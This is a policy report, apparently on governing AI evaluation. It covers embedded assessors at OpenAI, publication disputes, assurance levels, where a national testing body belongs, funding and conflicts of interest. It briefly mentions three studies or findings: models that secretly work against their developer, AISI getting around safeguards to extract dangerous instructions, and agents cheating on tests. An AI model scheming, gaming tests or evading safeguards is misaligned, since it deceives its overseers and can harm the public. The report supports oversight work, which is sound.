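| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
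| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors' access includes training data and unreleased models, which outside testers rarely see, but it is much narrower than an employee's. They can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*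 (2026), so a worried employee is unlikely to speak up.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can also ask to speak to more people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the assessor's team.

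Zvi's most important criticism is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They are mostly doing evaluations, not audits. Transluce's planned second assessment, in early 2027, would come closer to an audit, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results affect decisions to release a model.

#### The dispute over publishing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have softened.

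Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had previously worked with now decide their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies have reason to worry, because an evaluator who has watched one developer train a model could take its methods to a rival. They discussed having employees observe the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two companies at once. A ban would protect secrets, but qualified evaluators are scarce, and the ban would prevent the same people from comparing two companies directly.

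A trade secret can also be evidence of danger. A training method that encourages a model to deceive people is commercially sensitive, but it is also what the public most needs to know about. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI handles this fairly well. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers would know where the gaps are, but OpenAI would still have a large say in what counts as confidential. Kalkar and colleagues propose a neutral arbitrator for disputes over access, and disputes over redaction need one just as much.

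Evaluators face pressures besides contracts. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The visit grew from two days to six, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip. They changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after comments from OpenAI. They stood by their conclusions and said they had removed nothing important to them apart from the redactions. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident had affected how they wrote and edited the report.

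Better access also doesn't help much if nobody has time to read the records. The researchers had too much material to read and gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader of such a report needs to know how hard the assessor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this:

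| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor sees | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs |
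| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and use of computing power, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and the work of several independent teams | Completely new ways to cheat |

The cost estimates are very rough. In January 2026 the paper recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. According to the paper, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon.

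Suppose a developer sells a model called Heron and states that it cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. The company has four problems that it has not disclosed:

- With its filters off, Heron writes working attack code in standard tests.
- Staff ran one of the company's own tests five times and reported only the most reassuring score.
- A more capable successor, trained in secret, is already at work inside the company.
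- An executive has had the monitoring software altered to hide a small copy of Heron that has no safeguards.

An AAL-1 audit should find the first problem. If it found nothing, a reader could conclude that Heron had shown no such ability in a few weeks of standard testing. That would help a business choose a chatbot, but a reader would learn very little about the rest of the company.

At AAL-2 the auditors would repeat some of the company's tests and read its records, so they would have a good chance of noticing the missing scores. They would also check that the Heron they tested was the one on sale. A clean report would mean the company had followed its own release rules in the areas they sampled. An insurer could reasonably consider this when setting a price, though it would have to assume the company was not trying to deceive the auditors.

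Auditors would probably discover the secret successor at AAL-3, because they would account for the company's computing power and a large training run uses a great deal of it. Only AAL-4 aims to catch the executive, through methods that include hardware checks and rewards for employees who report hidden computing. A clean report at this level should persuade even a reader who thinks the company would cheat if it could. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying an agreement between the US and China.

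Real assessments don't fit the scale neatly. AISI's pre-release tests take weeks and focus on one model, which puts them near AAL-1, although AISI's elicitation and secret knowledge may reveal more than an ordinary audit at that level. Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI is as long as an AAL-2 audit and has some of the access, but covers only a few claims about one kind of risk. Accenture's work at Anthropic could not qualify for AAL-3, regardless of access, because someone other than the audited company must fund an AAL-3 audit.

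A company could also advertise a high level for a narrow audit, so the level should always appear beside the audit's scope. Published findings will still tend to look reassuring, because developers can normally fix faults before publication. A buyer would learn more from a report that lists the faults the auditor found and the developer corrected than from a clean one.

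## Where to place the body and which roles to keep apart

Most of the evidence behind a test report is secret, so few readers can check the report and the rest have to trust the organisation that produced it. That trust depends partly on who can dismiss the organisation's director, rewrite its instructions or stop it from publishing. In 2026 CAISI lost two directors within about three months, and AISI moved to a different government department. Neither change needed a vote in the legislature.

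A government could put the body in a ministry, a standards institute, a security agency or a regulator, or set it up at arm's length from all of them. These are rough judgements, and a well-written law could change most of them:

| Home | Access to models | Access to secrets | Hiring | Independence | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry (UK AISI) | Good, but voluntary | Good | Fairly good | Weak against ministers | Ministers answer to parliament |
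| Standards institute (US CAISI) | Good, but voluntary | Relies on other agencies | Difficult | Neutral reputation, little legal protection | Open about methods, less so about results |
| Security agency (US NSA) | Voluntary and brief | Best | Only people who can get a clearance | Strong against industry, weak against the executive | Mostly behind closed doors |
| Regulator (EU AI Office) | Legal right | Relies on member states | Mostly EU citizens, under EU staff rules | Part of the Commission | Strong: published law, courts, parliament |
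| Statutory body or non-profit | Depends on the law, or on invitations | Weak without cleared staff | Flexible | Best against ministers | Good for a statutory body, weak for a non-profit |

### A ministry

AISI's main advantage is that ministers listen to it. In November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it called this highly uncertain. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and called for an agreement among the G20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A laboratory in an agency further from ministers would probably have waited longer for an answer. But 10 Downing Street said AISI published the letter because Burnham asked it to, and a prime minister who disliked its contents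 could have kept it private.

A ministry also has easy access to secret information. The AI minister told Parliament that AISI works with the national security community (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). AISI has recruited reasonably well too, with more than 100 technical specialists by October (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

The disadvantage is that ministers can change the institute's purpose with an announcement. When it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, Kyle (2025), the science secretary, told a Commons committee that the name better reflected its work on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team for criminal misuse, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, and no longer focused on bias. The narrower remit is defensible,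 since testing for bias doesn't require state secrets. But Parliament didn't vote on the change, and a later minister could narrow the remit again.

The move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 created a different problem, because under the *Machinery of Government changes* that department also took over AI strategy and the job of getting the civil service to use more AI. A new AI Taskforce is supposed to "unlock the opportunities" of the technology. In September, Jade Leung became both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to that taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). This brings a safety expert into discussions of strategy, but it also ties the testers to a team that wants AI to spread.

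The US Atomic Energy Commission had a stronger version of this conflict, because it both promoted and licensed nuclear reactors until Congress split it up in 1974. AISI's conflict is milder because it licenses nothing. The conflict would become serious if ministers gave the institute power to block a model that their own strategy relied on.

A laboratory can also lose staff in a reorganisation. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

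A ministry is accountable in principle because ministers answer to Parliament, but MPs have had trouble arranging to meet the institute itself. The Commons business committee asked for a meeting in July 2026 and waited almost two months for a reply. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director that the institute had then proposed a date when members would be away.

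Whether a testing body sits inside the government makes little difference to some problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration temporarily blocked foreign testers from new American models. An independent British agency would have lost access just as quickly as AISI.

### A standards institute

NIST tested AI for the public long before it had an AI institute. Since 2017 it has ranked facial recognition systems by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Developers submit their systems voluntarily, and buyers use the rankings. Brookings cited this record as a reason to keep frontier testing at NIST, with permanent legal authority and nonpartisan experts.

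NIST's reputation for neutrality has not protected CAISI from politics. When Howard Lutnick renamed the centre in June 2025, he presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware judged that its core work on cyber, biological and chemical risks stayed much the same. The larger change was the instruction to assess foreign models, which drew a measurement laboratory into international competition.

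In spring 2026 the administration forced out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job. White House officials objected to his connection with Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The government was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. The Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

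It would have been reasonable to worry about bias, since CAISI tests both Anthropic's models and its rivals'. But Burns no longer owned the shares, and the department could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic. If the department had published a rule on hiring from developers, outsiders could have judged whether it was enforcing ethical standards or punishing a company's former employee.

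The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. His resignation is weaker evidence of interference, because an official said the appointment had been temporary from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department did not say when it would appoint a permanent director (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*).

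The turnover makes recruitment harder for an agency that already struggles to recruit, because engineers considering a job there will have noticed what happened to Burns. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI needed to attract talented people for "tours of duty".

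### A security agency

The NSA knows what foreign hackers can do, which is why Executive Order 14409 lets its director decide which models have dangerous cyber abilities. But its other work conflicts with testing, because the agency breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the NSA may prefer to exploit the flaw rather than have it fixed.

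NIST has had trouble from relying on the NSA. In 2006 it published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator the NSA had promoted. Cryptographers showed the next year that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept a secret way to predict its output. In 2013 leaked documents strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done this, and NIST told people to stop using the generator. An outside panel advised NIST in 2014 that it could keep consulting the NSA, but needed enough expertise of its own to judge the agency's advice and reject it if necessary. A civilian AI tester that relies on intelligence agencies for its knowledge of weapons needs the same ability.

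Secrecy also makes a security agency hard to hold to account. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a test from the political scientist Mark Bovens, under which somebody must be able to see what an organisation does, make it justify itself before a competent body and impose consequences if the justification is poor. Congressional intelligence committees can do all three with the NSA in private, but a developer that disputes a secret test result, or a hospital that wants to know whether a model is safe, can't even see what the agency does.

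### A regulator

The EU AI Office can legally demand access to a model, so it doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. Regulators can also be very accountable. Rost rates six arrangements for governing AI and gives the highest mark for accountability to the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions and a database of reported harms, holds public meetings of its advisers, and can order recalls. The ratings are one analyst's, but these mechanisms are easy to verify.

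The FDA's experience is weaker evidence that a regulator can evaluate frontier models. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, but most were narrow systems for tasks such as reading scans, and none used generative AI. The AI Office has to judge much more general systems. It is part of the European Commission, which also funds and promotes European AI, and member states hold most of the intelligence the Office would need.

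### An independent body

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, is a good model for an independent tester. Congress separated it from the transport department in 1974 so that it could criticise the department. Its five members serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board can't make rules, but the transport secretary has to answer its recommendations within 90 days.

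A non-profit such as METR is also independent of ministers, and it can hire a foreign researcher without waiting for a security clearance. But it sees only what developers choose to show it, and no legislature can dismiss its managers. A non-profit can still do a public job if the government appoints and supervises it. UKAS, for example, is a private company that the British government appointed as the national accreditation body.

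A statutory body with staff on loan from the intelligence agencies looks best in theory for testing frontier models, but it would require a new law and probably take several years to build. A country that already has a working laboratory could get much of the benefit sooner by passing a law that protects the laboratory where it is.

### Attempts to write the institutes into law

Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have a statutory basis yet. American legislators tried to establish the US institute through a spending bill in 2024, according to Brookings. Representative Jay Obernolte's newer bill, H.R. 9363, would make CAISI permanent. The House science committee advanced it on 25 June 2026 (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)), unanimously according to FedScoop. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

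Making the centre permanent would prevent a commerce secretary from abolishing it by memo. The White House could still replace a director after four days unless separate rules governed appointment and dismissal.

The British debate has been more about powers. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. The minister, Clark, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). Pressure for statutory powers has since grown. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on such powers for AISI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the House of Lords. Meanwhile, the government was resisting a proposal for a single cyber regulator.

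On 12 October 2026 the UK government promised stronger protections against AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). A week later the government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) appears to discuss the same clause, and describes a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

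Such a power could solve AISI's access problem. But if ministers decided when to use it, the institute would become more dependent on them, so a law that gives the government new powers over developers should also protect the testers from the government.

### Approving assessors and competing with them

An organisation that tests models and also approves other testers could treat those testers unfairly. It could reject a rival or write the approval criteria around its own methods. If an approved assessor used one of those methods and missed a danger, the organisation would have a reason to blame the assessor instead of the method.

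Under EU law, national accreditation bodies may not compete with the organisations they accredit. Under the AI Act, the authorities that approve notified bodies may not do those bodies' work or sell advice, and the officials who assess an application may not also decide on it. Kalkar and colleagues similarly separate assessors from the body that designates them. They would also have lawmakers decide which systems need an independent check, so that assessors can't decide for themselves which risks matter.

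CAISI doesn't sell tests, but it competes with private assessors for resources such as unreleased models, time before a launch and scarce engineers. A developer that has already given the government a model for two weeks may be unwilling to give a private assessor another two.

The usual reply is that someone who never tests AI models can't judge the people who do. This is a strong point because testing methods go out of date quickly. An official who last read an agent's transcript two years ago may not recognise how newer agents cheat. Accreditation bodies in other fields borrow experts from working laboratories, but many AI testing experts work for developers or for the assessors applying for accreditation.

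Both sides can get most of what they want if the national laboratory supplies the knowledge and a separate accreditor makes the decision. The laboratory would prepare proficiency tests, establish the reference values and lend staff for visits. The accreditor would weigh the evidence from these and approve or reject the applicant. The laboratory's staff should also take proficiency tests, preferably with items from a foreign institute, because otherwise nobody would check their work.

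American legislators moved in this direction when they rewrote their federal bill so that a new under secretary, rather than CAISI, would license assessors. Both would be in the Commerce Department, so the commerce secretary could still pressure either one.

NIST would need a similar division if NVLAP, its accreditation programme, started accrediting AI laboratories. Under NVLAP's current procedure, a laboratory facing revocation can appeal to the director of NIST. While Raman is also acting head of CAISI, that appeal would go to the person who runs the government's own AI testers. A small country might not be able to afford two organisations, but it can give the two decisions to different officials and send appeals to someone outside the body.

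### Testing and enforcement

The case for separating testers from regulators is that people are more open with somebody who can't punish them. In March 2026 the British government said AISI's close collaboration with developers let the two sides share information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute passes some of what it learns to regulators. For example, a minister told a parliamentary committee that it often talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator.

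Aviation provides better evidence because its regulators have tried both arrangements. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. Many pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the following year the FAA had NASA collect the reports instead. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation that a pilot reports promptly. The scheme has received well over a million reports. An AI company may be less forthcoming than a pilot because it has lawyers and shareholders to consider, but its engineers might behave much as pilots do.

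Goodwill helps less when a developer and a tester disagree. A member of the House of Lords said that before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos, AISI had found ways around their safeguards, some of which could reveal instructions for making dangerous substances. The member said Anthropic released the product anyway, and wanted AISI to have the power to delay such launches (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so weak safeguards alone can't be enough reason to stop a release. At present, the developer decides when a weakness is serious enough to do so.

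Regulators can get at least as much information as testers that developers work with voluntarily. Medical device makers, for example, give the FDA confidential data because they can't sell without its approval. Legal compulsion works well when officials know what to ask for, but less well for an odd result that an engineer has just noticed and nobody outside the company has heard about. Results of that kind come up in AISI's weekly meetings with a developer.

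A country can keep the testers separate from the regulator but require them to tell it about findings above a published level of danger. Developers would then know in advance which findings would stay confidential. The regulator could also order a test if a developer refused one. Some developers would say less about the worst risks, but the law could still guarantee the testers access to the model itself.

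### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

A government that leaves most testing to approved assessors still has to understand their work. The FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known example of a regulator failing to do so.

The FAA has let private individuals and companies do parts of its certification work for decades. At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 company employees acted on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw it. The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing first designed MCAS to make small corrections at high speed. In 2016 it made the software much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change and agreed that year to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

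MCAS took its readings from a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

An international team of aviation authorities reviewed the certification in 2019 and found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to judge Boeing's work on it independently. An investigation by the House transport committee (2020) described a simulator test, years before the crashes, in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anybody had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure.

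Delegation failed when the FAA handed over the checking of something new and lacked the knowledge to notice what was missing. Delegation alone doesn't explain the failure, since American air travel became far safer during the decades when the FAA was delegating more of its work. Approved AI assessors should be more independent than Boeing's employees, who were checking their own company's aircraft. But frontier AI is a harder case, because almost every model can do something new, whereas most of a new airliner resembles the previous one.

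In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it. The agency also can't delegate the checking of certain critical new features until its own staff have reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about them. A national AI body could likewise give assessors the established tests and test for new dangers in its own laboratory until it understands them. It should also repeat some of the assessors' tests to catch mistakes and keep its staff in practice.

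### Rules for the body itself

Some protections are useful wherever the body is placed. A director with a fixed term of, say, five years would outlast most ministers. The law should list the grounds for early dismissal, such as misconduct or an undisclosed financial interest, and require the government to give the legislature its reasons in writing. Fixed terms offer limited protection, though. President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, long before Brown's term was due to end. A duty to give reasons wouldn't prevent such a dismissal, but it would make a pretext easier to challenge.

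Published criteria protect both the body and the people it judges. They should cover how the body chooses models to test, what an assessor must show to be approved and which findings go to a regulator, but the body can keep its test questions and exact thresholds secret. If a minister wants the body to ignore one company or concentrate on another, staff can point to the published rule, and the minister has to change it openly.

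Developers and assessors also need a way to appeal, because a mistaken finding could block a company's launch or put an assessor out of business. The reviewers should not have worked on the original decision, and some will need security clearances to see the evidence. They should decide within a few weeks, since a ruling that takes six months would come too late to help a developer with a model ready for release. Urgent restrictions should stay in force during the appeal, because lifting them automatically could allow the release of a dangerous model.

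Conflict-of-interest rules are the hardest to write, because the people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for the companies that build them. A ban on former employees would have excluded Burns, but it would probably also exclude many of the best testers. New staff could instead sell their shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer for a year or two. They should also declare any job talks with a developer, especially if they come for short "tours of duty" before returning to industry.

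The head of a testing body should not hold a paid job at an AI developer. Recusal, or stepping aside from particular decisions, would not be enough, since almost every important decision would affect the developer or one of its rivals. A similar problem arose in Britain when Matt Clifford took a senior role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research, much of it related to AI. The chair of the Commons science committee called this a clear conflict of interest and asked the government whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

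The body should report directly to the legislature at least once a year. Its report could list the models it tested, how long it had with each, what access developers refused and any serious weakness that remained at release. Secret details could go to a committee cleared to see them. Developers could have 90 days to reply in public, as the transport secretary has when replying to the NTSB. The law should set the publication date, so that the body doesn't need a minister's permission to publish bad news.

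## Budgets, fees, pay and computing power

A minister who can't dismiss a testing body's director or delay its reports can still cut its budget. The budget also determines how many engineers the body can hire and how long it can let an AI agent work on a difficult task. Britain and the United States spend very different amounts on similar work.

### What the bodies have now

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. It has more than 100 technical staff and can award over £15 million in research grants. On 24 October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million but did not say how many years the money has to cover (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's budget by about 60%, to £106 million a year. In its own budget proposals, the trade association techUK had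 asked for an increase (techUK, *Budget Bytes*, 2026).

CAISI has a much smaller budget. It received $10 million in each of the three fiscal years up to 2026, FedScoop reports. The law that funded it for 2026 gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million to expand the work through CAISI (Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*). The law set no minimum for the centre, so NIST could legally have spent less. NIST's own figure for the year is slightly higher, at $11 million.

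AISI's budget is therefore roughly eight times CAISI's, although most of the leading developers are American. The difference in resources is somewhat smaller than that, because CAISI can borrow experts on weapons and hacking from agencies that pay them out of other budgets.

Other countries' figures are harder to compare. Canada started its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, which is less per year than CAISI gets. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but that total included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as people who can test a model.

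### What CAISI might get in 2027

The White House has asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows an increase from $11 million to $28 million. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026), a briefing for a July hearing, puts the new total at $27 million. The difference is probably $947,000 in routine adjustments that NIST counted and the committee didn't.

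The request includes 34 new posts for NIST's AI work. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models. The $5 million would be welcome, since CAISI stopped publishing its research in 2026.

The same request would cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. Biotechnology would lose $19 million, a third of its funding. CAISI tests whether models could help somebody make a biological weapon, so it could end up with more testers of its own but fewer NIST biologists to consult.

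Congress is also considering H.R. 9363, the bill to make CAISI permanent. According to Roll Call, it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That is less than the White House has already requested, and a separate law would still have to provide the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need close to $100 million a year. He proposed that figure as an amendment but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to let CAISI hire enough technical experts for its work, according to the House Science Committee's record.

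None of this money has arrived. Congress had passed no regular spending bill for 2027 when the fiscal year began on 1 October. A stopgap law keeps spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), an article on military construction in The Vanguard USA. The stopgap presumably applies to CAISI too, and CAISI can't safely offer jobs that depend on money Congress may not approve.

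### Pay

AISI's solution to low government salaries is to add a large allowance. One of its job advertisements, *Cyber Security researcher*, lists these packages:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–39,280 | £65,000–75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–52,505 | £85,000–95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–59,195 | £105,000–115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–66,230 | £125,000–135,000 |
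| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

More than half of the pay at the top level is an allowance. The institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension, which adds about £19,900 at that level. If the contribution were calculated on the allowance too, it would be about £42,000.

These are high salaries for British public research. They start well above the £45,505 to £51,465 that The Alan Turing Institute offered in 2026 for a job in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, another government initiative. But AISI has to recruit from the companies whose models it tests, and they pay far more.

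The problem is worse in the US, where civil service salaries normally stop just below $200,000. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, excluding shares. If CAISI filled 34 posts at $500,000 each instead of $200,000, it would spend an extra $10.2 million a year, about as much as its whole budget for 2026. The short "tours of duty" that Michael Kratsios favours would be cheaper, but staff who plan to return to a developer have a reason not to upset it.

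### Computing power

Testing itself has become a large expense. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can underestimate what a model can do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

A rough calculation shows how expensive testing an agent can be. AISI allows an agent 100 million tokens per attempt on one of its cyber ranges. With that limit, an agent attempting 40 tasks ten times each could use 40 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the test would cost $200,000. Repeating it for 40 models would cost $8 million, which is most of CAISI's 2026 budget. Most tasks need far fewer tokens, but the tasks that need this many tend to be those that resemble a serious attack.

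AISI has priority access to public computers that cost more than £1.5 billion, but it shares them with other researchers, so their cost isn't a measure of its own resources. AISI can use them for research and to test open-weight models, but it can't run a closed model on them unless the developer hands over the weights. It therefore normally has to test closed models on the developer's computers. A developer may waive the charge for using its computers, but the tester then depends on it for computing power as well as access.

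### An office with duties and no budget

Critics of the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would license private assessors, object that it barely provides for the office that would run the scheme. The bill mentions the new under secretary of commerce for AI security only in a single line of its definitions. It doesn't authorise any money for the office or let the office pay experts above the normal scale. The bill's only fees would cover the cost of handling developers' disclosure statements.

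The office would nevertheless have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, licences and conflicts of interest, and to set up a confidential incident-reporting system. It would then have to judge applications from assessors, read their reports and advise the commerce secretary on emergency orders. The June draft had given most of this work to CAISI and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, along with special powers to raise pay and wider powers to charge fees.

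Congress can fund an office through its yearly spending laws, and the sponsors still have time to amend the bill. But a new office would have to find a head, buildings and staff before it could write anything, and 180 days is short even for an existing agency. It would also compete for the same few experts as CAISI, which is in the same department. If the office had too few people to read the assessors' reports, a bad assessor could keep its licence for years.

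### Taxes, fees and levies

Taxation is the simplest way to pay for a national body. The public, which benefits from safer models, pays for it, and no developer can threaten to withhold funding. But the budget depends on politics. CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million for three years while models improved greatly. The president signed the 2026 spending law on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year it funded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

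Alternatively, developers could pay a fee for each assessment. This spares taxpayers and charges most to the companies that need the most testing. But a laboratory has to pay its staff even when nobody brings it a model. If its fixed costs are $8 million a year, it must charge $400,000 per assessment to cover them if it does 20 a year, and $800,000 if it does ten. Where testing is voluntary, a higher price may drive away more customers. The laboratory also has a reason to please its regular customers.

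A levy avoids the second problem by charging every covered developer, whether or not it asks for a test. Somebody, preferably the legislature, sets the total budget, and a formula divides it:

fee = budget × the developer's revenue / all covered revenue

Take a budget of $100 million and three imaginary developers: Ash, Birch and Cedar. Ash and Cedar sell nothing but AI. Birch belongs to a company that makes most of its money from advertising. The choice of which revenue to count makes an enormous difference:

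| Developer | AI revenue | Fee if only AI revenue counts | Total revenue | Fee if all revenue counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | $60 billion | $60 million | $60 billion | $16.2 million |
| Birch | $30 billion | $30 million | $300 billion | $81.1 million |
| Cedar | $10 billion | $10 million | $10 billion | $2.7 million |

If the fee is based on AI revenue, each company pays 0.1% of that revenue, which all of them could easily afford. This seems fairer, but Birch could reduce its fee by giving its AI away with other products and reporting the income as advertising. A fee on all revenue is harder to evade, but Birch would also pay it on income that has nothing to do with AI.

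Because the budget is fixed, one company's growth also changes the others' fees. If Ash's AI revenue doubled and nothing else changed, its fee would rise to $75 million, while Birch's would fall to $18.75 million and Cedar's to $6.25 million.

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A company that publishes a powerful model's weights for free might owe no fee, although its model could need more testing than Cedar's. A minimum fee for every developer above a certain level of capability or computing power would partly fix this.

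A levy settles who pays for assessments, but if Ash can still choose its own assessor, much of the old problem remains.

### When the client chooses

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the usual warning about letting companies choose and pay their own assessors. Banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid rating agencies to rate their safety. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that didn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, and many of the securities lost most of their value when house prices fell. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

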